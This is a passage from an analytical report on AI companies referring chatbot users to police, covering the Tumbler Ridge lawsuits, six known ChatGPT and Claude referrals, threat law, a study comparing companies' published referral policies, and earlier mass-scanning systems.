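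Gun owners ask about safety switches and ammunition every day, and anyone following the news might ask how the public reacts to shootings. Together the questions are alarming, especially to a reader who knows what happened next. To catch such a user, a company would need software that connects harmless-looking questions, which OpenAI says it is building, and reviewers would have to see the flag before the user acted. Software sensitive enough to do this would also flag many hunters and students. The Florida case therefore supports more searching of conversations, if it supports any change in monitoring, while Tumbler Ridge supports changing how companies respond to what they find.

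Florida officials have focused more on the chatbot's answers than on the lack of a report to police. The accused man allegedly took advice from ChatGPT, and the state's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, becoming the first American state to sue the company. The suit accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. A company could lose on those claims even if it had no duty to call the police, and it could address them by changing what the chatbot says.

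### Disagreements inside OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's 2026 report on disputes within OpenAI describes other hard decisions besides Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee, for example, but not a teenager in Texas. Those two outcomes and the argument over Van Rootselaar are evidence that trained staff looking at the same material can disagree about the threshold for reporting a user.

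Disagreement of that kind is a reason to doubt that any wording will settle difficult cases, but it is not evidence that OpenAI chose wrongly in either state. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing what the reviewers saw and the criteria they applied, and OpenAI has published neither. Kwon says staff make decisions that they may think about for the rest of their lives. That is easy to believe, and it suggests that after February 2026, a reviewer who remembers Tumbler Ridge will find it harder to close a file without a referral, even when the criteria don't require one.

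### The lawsuits

The parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar critically wounded sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that the company knew Van Rootselaar was planning a mass attack, according to The Associated Press (2026). On 29 April, families of seven victims sued in the United States. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, played a crucial role. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more complaints.

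British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed those new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province also sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It said in its motions that the shooting involved the province's policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs.

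On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. They mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games, and that neither of them had a duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The free speech argument addresses only part of the case. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI both of aiding the attack and of failing to report it. If ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that could defeat the claim that they aided the attack. It is harder to see how it would defeat the second claim, because that claim is about something OpenAI did not say.

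Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his duty-to-warn claim on the Tarasoff rule for psychotherapists. He argues that ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but it may not defeat the claim, because the California Supreme Court has recognised special relationships outside therapy.

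The same court's Thompson ruling on nonspecific threats is a more serious obstacle for Stacey. The plaintiffs say reviewers saw a threat to real people, but they will probably need to show that those people were identifiable in June 2025. According to prosecutors' account of her messages to Bryant, she was still deciding between a school and a mall the following January.

No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. If the suits are not dismissed, evidence exchanged before trial could show who overruled whom. Separately, OpenAI has asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

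### Cases known by their outcome

The public knows about Van Rootselaar's account because she killed eight people, which led reporters and lawyers to look into her conversation. Nobody has followed up on the other conversations that OpenAI's staff debated in 2025 to find out what those users did. Like the studies of past attackers, the case therefore cannot show how many similar conversations were not followed by violence.

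Cases chosen this way can show that a miss happened and at what stage. At Tumbler Ridge, the first miss came after human review, and the second came when OpenAI failed to recognise a returning user. These cases are not enough to calculate a miss rate, which would require a count of all the attackers who used ChatGPT, including those who never mentioned violence to it and those whom OpenAI reported in time. If a referral prevents an attack, there are no victims to sue, and newspapers may never report it.

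The reassessment that Solomon requested could fill part of the gap. If OpenAI published how many accounts from that year it would now refer, and the police could establish what happened to the users, the results would be far better evidence about the new threshold than the one well-known account.

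## Users who were reported

After a referral, the police can check a conversation against the rest of the user's life, such as whether he owns a gun or has been following the person he wrote about. Six referrals from 2026, not counting that of the student in Tennessee, are public in enough detail to compare. Three of the users had written to ChatGPT and three to Claude.

### Reports about ChatGPT users

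On 3 April, RAID, a French police tactical unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. He had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill a spy from the CIA, Mossad or the French agency DGSI, and asked where he could find a gun. Officers searched his home and found no weapon. According to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*, prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities sent him to hospital against his will.

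Particle News credits the FBI with detecting the conversation and alerting the French police through Pharos, their portal for reports of illegal online content. More likely, OpenAI found the conversation and told the FBI, since OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations itself and went to the FBI in the Florida and Brazilian cases below. However, this is only an inference from those cases.

The Florida case began in March, when Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, wrote to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend: "I will kill her by the end of this month." He listed her hobbies and the places she went. He planned to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym, and to shoot her and then himself if she rejected him. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he claimed to have bought three guns and sent her photographs of weapons.

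OpenAI told the FBI, which told the local police. The police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages since the relationship ended, TechSpot reports. He had also called and texted her repeatedly. Officers arrested him in May, and his employer dismissed him. *Un internaute condamné après avoir été dénoncé au FBI par ChatGPT* (Leduc, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 13 August. The plea deal spared him prison and a felony record. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, and may not contact the woman. His lawyer said that Zhou had struggled with his mental health and had never owned a gun.

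Correio Braziliense (2026) reported on 27 June that police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had arrested a father over his conversations with ChatGPT. He had written that he intended to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which contacted Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes the father's plans to harm both the boy and himself. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a man who expected to die would have no need to escape the payments. The difference matters because a suicidal father might need urgent psychiatric care as well as arrest.

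### Reports about Claude users

One Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned his account and reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

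An Anthropic spokesperson said its safeguards process was "working as intended". But if reviewers saw the message on Friday and believed it, they waited more than three days to report a man with a rifle and a named target. If they first saw it on Tuesday, the process would be too slow to stop many imminent attacks.

The American Prospect points out that the company also declined to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. So the officers had to assess the threat from Anthropic's description and could not judge for themselves whether the man sounded serious.

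The Lee County case moved faster. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old Florida woman told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026) attributes this account to the arrest report and says Anthropic has not confirmed it.

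Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she faced a felony charge by 30 September and that the court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

In the newest case, from South Korea, a man in his forties who was annoyed by Claude's answers threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic immediately reported him to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced his IP address and went to his apartment in Namyangju on 2 December to look for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby. They found none. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*).

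Four of the six reports went through the FBI, including all three about people outside the United States. In the Korean case, eight days passed between the threat and the visit, even though Anthropic reported the threat at once. The visit would have been far too late if the man had been dangerous and close to his target.

Two of the three Claude users had threatened Anthropic or its staff. Anyone who receives a threat may call the police, so in one respect these reports are the easiest to defend. Anthropic also had grounds for concern. Days after the San Francisco messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But most threatened companies cannot search the private writing of the person who threatened them. The American Prospect quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". A company that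 reviews threats against itself may overestimate the danger, and outsiders have no way to check its assessment.

### Whether the referrals prevented harm

| Case | Time from message to response | Evidence beyond the conversation | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Unknown | No weapon at his home | Arrest by a tactical unit | Prosecutors dropped the case; hospital against his will |
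| Zhou, Florida | About two months to arrest | Calls, texts and anonymous messages to the woman | Arrest | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo | Unknown | Unknown | Arrest | Unknown |
| San Francisco | More than three days to police report | Unknown | Account ban and police report | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Lee County | At most four days to arrest | Unknown | Arrest at home | Felony charge, result unknown |
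| Namyangju | Eight days to police visit | No explosives at his home | Home visit and search | Police closed the case |

A referral prevented an attack only if the user would otherwise have carried it out and the police response stopped him. Evidence from outside the conversation can help show whether he would have attacked. The police can check whether he had a weapon, had gone near the target or had followed any part of his plan.

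The evidence of danger is strongest in Zhou's case, because he was already harassing the woman he wrote about. But he had said he would kill her by the end of March, and he had not done so when the police arrested him in May. He may have lost his nerve, postponed the plan or never meant it. The arrest and the no-contact order addressed the stalking, which was a serious harm whether or not he would have killed her. If the stalking stopped, the referral prevented further harm from it.

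The Brazilian case is harder to judge without knowing what the father had done to prepare and when he was next due to see his son. The referral could still have been right even if it prevented nothing, because the company had to decide on what it knew at the time. An eight-year-old can do little to protect himself from a parent, so even a modest probability of murder would justify calling the police.

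The OECD database treats both cases as successes. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* describes the arrest as preventing physical harm, and the Brazilian entry uses similar reasoning. Both entries are AI-generated, and the OECD warns that its database does not represent its official views. An arrest is weak evidence that an attack was coming, because the police also arrest people who would have done nothing. A count of prevented attacks based on entries like these would therefore include some cases where there was no attack to prevent.

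The man in Strasbourg had been asking how to get a gun, so he could have been dangerous even though none was found. Judging how dangerous he was would require knowing whether he had tried to buy a weapon or identified a particular agent. His psychiatric history might explain why he asked. Treatment might have helped him, but it is impossible to say whether it prevented a killing.

The woman in Lee County wrote that she would attack "right now" and was still typing to Claude twenty hours later. The important facts are whether she really had a new gun and whether she had gone near the sheriff's office. In San Francisco, the police would need to know whether the man had bought the rifle.

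The Korean referral is the clearest false positive of the six and almost certainly did not prevent an attack. The man had no explosives, lived across the Pacific from the building he threatened, and had an obvious reason to be angry with a chatbot.

### Whether words typed to a chatbot can be a criminal threat

The Korean police considered whether they could charge the man, because he had made the threat to a chatbot and not in public. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that they closed the case after the search, so no court there will rule on the question. French prosecutors dropped the Strasbourg case partly because it consisted only of questions to an AI. Prosecutors in Florida charged the Lee County woman.

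The Florida law, section 836.10, forbids sending a written threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quoted that wording when the law was already controversial in the same county. A prosecutor could argue that the woman sent her messages to Anthropic's servers and that an employee viewed them.

Her lawyer could answer that this reading is far too broad, because it would cover an angry note saved in an online storage account if the storage company's employees might be able to open it. The phrase more naturally describes a message or post that somebody else is meant, or at least likely, to see, whereas she said she was writing a diary.

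The prosecutor's reading also has the odd result that Anthropic's monitoring would help to complete the crime. If the same woman had typed the same words into a model running on her own computer, she would have sent them to nobody. And the more clearly a company warns that its staff may read conversations, the easier it is to argue that users knew another person might see a threat. The openness about monitoring that critics of referral want could therefore make users easier to convict.

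American prosecutors must also satisfy the First Amendment. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that they must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. Users who honestly believe nobody will read their messages are not consciously disregarding that risk, even if they should have known better. After the woman's arrest, Sheriff Carmine Marceno warned that users "are never truly anonymous". The publicity may make it harder for later users to claim they didn't know their messages could be read, but it isn't evidence of what she believed in September.

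Zhou's conviction does not settle whether his conversations with ChatGPT would have been a crime on their own. He had also sent messages to the woman herself, and because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide the question.

The law of threats applies more readily to angry outbursts than to secret plans, although a secret plan may be far more dangerous. Someone who means to kill a person without warning may take care not to threaten them. Prosecutors could consider a charge of attempted murder, but American law generally requires a substantial step towards the killing, and describing the plan to a chatbot may not be enough. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so a plan shared only with a chatbot does not qualify.

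### Using a warning as evidence

A company that refers a user in an emergency may have only a few messages and little time, and it acts on suspicion because someone could die if it waits. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and US police would normally need a warrant to obtain the content of the conversation from the company. Prosecutors who use a referred conversation are relying on evidence that the company released under the looser emergency standard.

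In Lee County, detaining the woman dealt with any immediate danger and let deputies check whether she had a gun. But the felony charge carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The sheriff's office was also investigating a threat against itself, so she could reasonably want someone else to decide how serious the threat was.

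The consequences for a reported user depend heavily on where the user lives. McArthur found that police had used the same Florida law to arrest at least two dozen children in Lee County between the start of 2020 and late 2022. The Korean police responded to an outburst about explosives with a search and then left. The Florida woman had mentioned a gun and threatened a nearby building, which was a good reason to respond faster, but the speed of the response doesn't determine what punishment she deserves.

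A company cannot control what happens to users after it reports them, but it can consider the likely consequences first. Where police tend to charge people for what they write to a chatbot, a mistaken report does more harm, so the company should require stronger evidence of danger before making one.

Zhou's case is the best argument for allowing prosecution, because his punishment also protects the woman. His probation forbids contact with her for eight years and restricts his access to firearms, whereas a conversation with the police might have frightened him only briefly. A court could impose those terms only because prosecutors brought a case.

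However, the police had his calls and messages to the woman and could have built a stalking case on them, so his case does not show that prosecutors need the chatbot conversation itself. A rule against using referred conversations as evidence, like the one Cheon and colleagues propose, would probably have made little difference to his prosecution. It would matter much more in Lee County, where the charge is based on the messages to Claude.

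Such a rule would need careful wording. The police found Zhou's former girlfriend because OpenAI reported him, so a rule that also excluded everything the police discovered by following up a referral might have blocked the stalking charges too. Excluding only the conversation would let the police act on a warning but still require them to find other evidence of a crime.

Whatever the company intended, Anthropic's refusal to hand over the San Francisco messages left the police with a warning but not the text. To get the text, they would have needed some further legal process, much as they would under proposals for separate judicial review. But officers need to read a message to tell whether it is a joke or a plan. Letting them read it to assess the danger, but not use it at trial, would avoid that problem.

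### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

The table leaves out most reports, so one fairly convincing case out of six does not mean a success rate of 17%. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, and none of them is in the table, where its three cases all began before July. Anthropic's total is unknown, though The American Prospect describes its reports to police departments across the country as routine.

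The public usually learns about a referral when the police announce an arrest, prosecutors file a charge or a journalist obtains a police report. A short visit that ends with an apology may leave no public record, and users the police decide not to contact may never know they were reported. Court records don't give a full count either. TechSpot describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in only 12 public court cases over two years, including some conversations that the police had found on people's phones.

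This selection could make referral look either better or worse than it is. Police have reason to publicise an arrest that seems to have stopped a murder, and newspapers have reason to cover a tactical unit sent after a man who swore at a chatbot. Less dramatic results are easier to miss. A family that locks away its guns after a police visit might not want to tell anyone why, and a harmless user who was badly frightened by a visit might be too embarrassed to complain if that meant repeating what he had written.

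## What the companies' published policies say

Anyone can read the rules that AI companies publish about contacting the police, whereas referrals themselves become public partly by chance. In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected the published rules of six American companies and compared them with the conditions they think a referral should meet. They found no earlier study that had done this.

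### Contextual integrity

The conditions are based on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a liver specialist. If the doctor told the patient's employer, the patient would lose privacy, even though one more person learns the fact in either case.

Nissenbaum describes a flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. A change in any of them creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

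When a man asks ChatGPT where his former manager lives, OpenAI's software is at first the only recipient of his message, on the condition that it uses the message to answer him. Scanning the message changes the purpose, human review and referral to the police add new recipients, and a prosecution changes the purpose again. Cheon and colleagues assess each step separately, so a good reason to warn the police is not automatically a good reason to prosecute him.

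The theory is easiest to apply where norms are settled, as they are for doctors but not for chatbots. Cheon and colleagues start from a baseline in which a company uses conversations only to answer the user. They acknowledge that this baseline is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who regards safety checks as part of the service would choose a different baseline and ask less of the companies.

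Cheon and colleagues looked to three older settings for exceptions to the baseline. People tell counsellors dangerous things, as they do chatbots, but counsellors owe them professional confidentiality. Companies store and monitor social media posts, but users write those for others to read. Email providers also hold private messages, but people write them to other people. Cheon and colleagues took most of their safeguards from counselling and private messages.

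### Eight conditions for a referral

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does a person decide, from facts in the conversation, using factors the company has published? | Required |
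| 5. Recipient | Do the police receive only risks to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimisation | Does the company disclose what types of information it passes on, and pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish its writer? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure? Does it tell the user once the danger has passed? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

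A referral that fails a required condition is unjustified. A company may depart from a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception it has already published. Ignoring a recommended condition leaves the user less protected but does not make the referral unjustified.

Cheon and colleagues set these strengths by comparing three sets of American rules that let people break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm, so severity is a required condition. Only California's rules require an identifiable or foreseeable victim, so that condition is presumptive.

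They did not follow this method throughout. All three sets of rules require urgency in some form, but the list makes imminence only a presumptive condition. It also requires human review, which none of the rules do. Both choices are sensible, since a strict imminence rule would miss a user who had bought a weapon but not chosen a day, and an arrest made without review would be hard to undo. Still, the list is a proposal about what companies ought to do, and a critic could start from the same statutes and rank the conditions differently.

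Under the exception, a threat need not be imminent or have an identifiable target if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out. A user who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack, but has no date or place, could qualify. A user who angrily writes "I want to kill them", but shows no sign of means or preparation, would not qualify, though the company might point him to counselling. If a user plans to kill his family and then himself, the police should receive only the part about the danger to the family.

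This test might not have allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. She described gun violence over several days, but the public doesn't know whether she also described preparations. If she didn't, the exception would not have covered the case that did most to create the demand for referral.

### How the evaluators read the documents

The sample contained 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. It included privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices, rules for government requests and reports on those requests. Companies scatter their rules, so a reader needs several documents for each one. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study by King, Klyman and colleagues of how AI developers handle chat data, found that OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies.

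Three of the study's authors judged each company on the first six criteria and on the two halves of the eighth, which made 48 cells. They left out the seventh because only the state can meet it. Each of them independently rated every cell on a scale from the most specific disclosure to none. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 cells (85%), and a two-to-one majority settled the rest.

Some of that agreement came from easy questions, such as whether a company promises to tell users about a referral, where the answer was always no. All seven disagreements concerned severity, minimisation or advance notice, where the evaluators agreed on only 11 of 18 cells. The evaluators also worked from the same guidelines, and Cheon and colleagues concede that the agreement shows how consistently the guidelines were applied, not whether they were sound.

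### What each company discloses

| Company | Grounds for telling the authorities | Does it state that a person decides? | Information it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Types named, no limit on amount |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | No | Types named, "limited information" |
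| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, including risk of death, fraud and threats to its property | No | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property; also its own discretion | No | Types named, list left open |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or anyone's personal safety | No | Types named, no limit on amount |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | "Personal information" |

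On this reading, only OpenAI limited referral to imminent risks to others. It was also the only company to rule out police referral for self-harm, in its August 2025 notice. Under the other five companies' policies, a suicidal user's conversation could reach the police. xAI and Google do not name the police as a recipient and reserve only a general right to disclose information.

Several entries depend on how one reads a sentence. Microsoft's promise to pass on limited information comes from a company-wide page, and its documents don't establish that the page covers its chatbot, Copilot. Anthropic's mention of imminent physical harm or death is in its policy on government requests, so Cheon and colleagues did not count it. If that passage also covers reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative, Anthropic has named imminence as one ground for a report. Meta says it may contact the police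 "based on our assessment" but doesn't specify who makes the assessment.

No company requires the target to be identifiable, lists the facts that decide a referral, or promises to tell the user afterwards. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk, but a user can't tell from it whether buying a gun would count for more than naming a victim. Cheon and colleagues want companies to disclose the facts that decide a referral but keep the detection algorithm secret, which would limit how much attackers could learn.

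Cheon and colleagues' standard for a justified referral requires the company to publish the factors that decide it, and no company does. By that standard, every referral these companies have made would be unjustified. Even a report about a man who wrote that he would stab a named person tonight would fail, though Cheon and colleagues say elsewhere that a company should refer such a case. It seems better to treat missing criteria as a fault in the company's policy than as a reason to condemn each report made under it.

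When a government makes an emergency request, Google promises to notify the user if it learns that the emergency has passed, and Meta makes a similar commitment. Neither promises this for referrals it starts itself. The needs of an investigation can't easily explain this omission, because the police have the same need for secrecy in both situations.

Companies can publish specific policies, as OpenAI and Meta do for alerts to a user's friends or family. OpenAI states that a trained person reviews every alert to a user's trusted contact, that it tries to finish the review in under an hour, and that the alert contains no transcript. Meta describes the kinds of conversation that lead it to alert a teenager's parents. OpenAI has published more about how it would contact a ChatGPT user's friend than about how it would contact the police.

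### Which OpenAI document prevails

OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 describes referrals when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its US privacy policy, updated on 10 September 2026, is far broader and allows the company to share personal data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. Neither ground requires violence or urgency, and OpenAI has not said which document governs referrals.

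Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the notice because it deals specifically with referral. The privacy policy could arguably take priority instead, because it is newer and OpenAI could have added the narrower limit when updating it. If the privacy policy takes priority, none of the six companies limits referral to physical harm, imminent danger or risks to others.

The evaluators first used that broader reading, and all three judged that OpenAI had not narrowed its grounds. The team then adopted the rule that specific provisions prevail, which reversed the result. When the evaluators judged the affected cells again, all three found that OpenAI had narrowed its grounds.

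The conflict would matter if, for example, OpenAI reported a user over stolen goods. The user could cite the notice, and OpenAI could cite the privacy policy. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to the policy stating that proactive referral follows the safety notice. This would require little of OpenAI if the notice already describes what it does. They accept that companies may want room to handle unforeseen dangers and avoid liability. But they argue that the company should bear the burden of vague rules because it is the one that sends the conversation outside the company.

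### A judge between referral and punishment

Most of the other proposals ask companies to meet the criteria in plain terms. A company would state firm conditions instead of examples, and confirm that a person decides. It would give the police only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and require legal process for anything more. It would tell the user once the danger had passed, unless that would obstruct an investigation or raise the risk again.

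They address their most ambitious proposal to legislatures. A judge would review the case before the state could punish the writer of a referred conversation for the conversation itself. The judge could examine whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the writer had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

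The proposal is therefore narrower than a ban on using chats in court. Zhou's messages to ChatGPT could still have served as evidence of stalking. In Lee County, a judge would first consider whether the woman really had a new gun or had taken some other step. Cheon and colleagues don't specify whether the prosecution would have to stop if she had done nothing, and her case would depend on the answer.

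### What the companies count

Christakis found that companies disclose almost nothing about their criteria for referring conversations, how many they refer, or their error rates. He treats referral as one of four ways a conversation can leave the user's control, along with government demands, lawsuits and data breaches. All four rely on the same stored record, which companies keep partly because features such as memory make a chatbot more useful. Better referral rules would not address the other three, so he wants legal limits combined with systems that the provider itself cannot read.

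OpenAI regularly reports how many government requests it receives. Between July and December 2025, it disclosed content from 84 accounts, and it disclosed other data, such as names and payment details, from 307. The US government requires companies to report national security demands in ranges, and OpenAI reported between 0 and 249. In the next six months, requests for content nearly doubled and requests for other data nearly tripled, according to OpenAI's transparency page.

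The same page gives the number of reports of child sexual abuse material but not the number of violence referrals, which became public separately. Like the child-abuse total, a regularly published count of violence referrals would not reveal anything about any particular user.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Case studies can show what kinds of misuse a company finds, but not how often it reports users to the police.

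OpenAI is the only company in the sample known to have published a count of its violence referrals, and none of the companies is known to have published the outcomes. The companies may not know the outcomes themselves unless the police tell them.

### Written rules and actual decisions

A company can be more careful in practice than its published policies require. Anthropic does not state that a person decides on referrals, but according to the Lee County arrest report, human reviewers read the woman's messages before the company contacted the authorities. Its terms allow it to give the police what users type, yet it withheld the messages in San Francisco.

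The documents can also make a process look more orderly than it is. OpenAI has published the clearest procedure of the six companies, but its executives allegedly overruled investigators before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Users can't tell from the procedure whether executives can do that. Written policies may also lag behind decisions, since OpenAI described its looser threshold to a Canadian minister two months before it published one.

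Markus Brinsa, in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Its policies set out what it may do, he writes, but not who does it, how fast, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. He discusses *AI Accomplices?*, a November 2026 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In it, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu publish on their websites about violent content. Including Baidu extends the comparison beyond the American companies that Cheon and colleagues studied. But websites can't show how staff decide a particular case.

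Cheon and colleagues suggest comparing a company's published criteria with its transparency reports and known referrals. This could show whether the company had reported people its own rules should have protected. To find dangerous users whom reviewers dismissed, an auditor would also need to read a sample of the conversations that the software flagged but the company never reported.

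## The record of earlier systems that scanned everyone

The results of older systems that searched large populations for danger are better documented than those of AI companies' monitoring. Each system looked for something different, so their error rates don't apply directly to chatbots. The records are more useful for learning how police cope with reports, how mistakes affect harmless people, and whether a system is later used for other purposes.

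### Images of child abuse

US law has for years required platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The law does not require platforms to search for this material, but the big ones do. NCMEC tries to locate the user, and sometimes the victim, then sends the report to the relevant police force, as Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*.

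Scanning is most exact when software compares files with the digital fingerprints of illegal images that investigators have already identified. The software doesn't have to interpret anything, and a correct match is itself evidence of a crime because possessing the image is illegal. Chatbot monitoring has neither advantage, because it has to interpret new messages that aren't on any list, and correctly recognising a threat doesn't establish that the user will attack.

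Even with these advantages, the reports have overwhelmed the police. For a study of the CyberTipline published in 2024, Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and the platforms, according to Newser's *AI-generated child sex abuse may swamp tip line*. The researchers' own summary, Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, calls the system enormously valuable and credits it with the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders. But the researchers found that officers could not accurately judge which reports to investigate first. Many reports lacked the detail officers needed, according to HSToday's *Stanford report calls for overhaul of online child exploitation reporting system*. Some were false alarms, and others concerned widely shared memes. The researchers suggested that platforms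 label these memes so that officers could tell them from urgent cases.

A trivial report, such as one about a meme, does harm if an officer reads it while a report about a child in danger waits. OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months are far too few to cause such a backlog, but a law requiring every AI company to report every worrying conversation could cause one.

Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child abuse commissioner counted 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, and the other 48% were not. A BKA chart gives 55,635 reports for 2020, so the total nearly quadrupled in four years.

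heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times. That doesn't make the success rate 8%, since one case can combine many reports. Nor does "irrelevant" always mean that the software was wrong, because German law may allow an image that an American platform has to report or prefers to report.

Opponents of scanning often cite a worse figure from Switzerland. According to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigned against the practice, the Swiss federal police found about 80% of such reports irrelevant to criminal law. Germany's count is better evidence because its police published the totals behind it.

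Yet the German government told the Bundestag that a considerable share of the cases police solve in this field depends on these reports. A system can therefore be wrong about half the time and still be worth having, if someone checks each report before officers visit anyone. The BKA checks a report by looking at a picture, but most threats come with no equivalent evidence, and police often have to visit the user to find out whether he is dangerous.

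Mistakes can still do serious harm. In 2022 the New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, which was new and so could not have been on a list of known images. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. His case is closer to chatbot monitoring than matching known images is, because the software had to classify an unfamiliar picture without information about why it was taken.

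### The European Union's temporary rules

European privacy law would ordinarily prevent messaging services from scanning private messages for child sexual abuse, but in 2021 the EU created a temporary exception for companies that wanted to. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, though not for end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under the exception.

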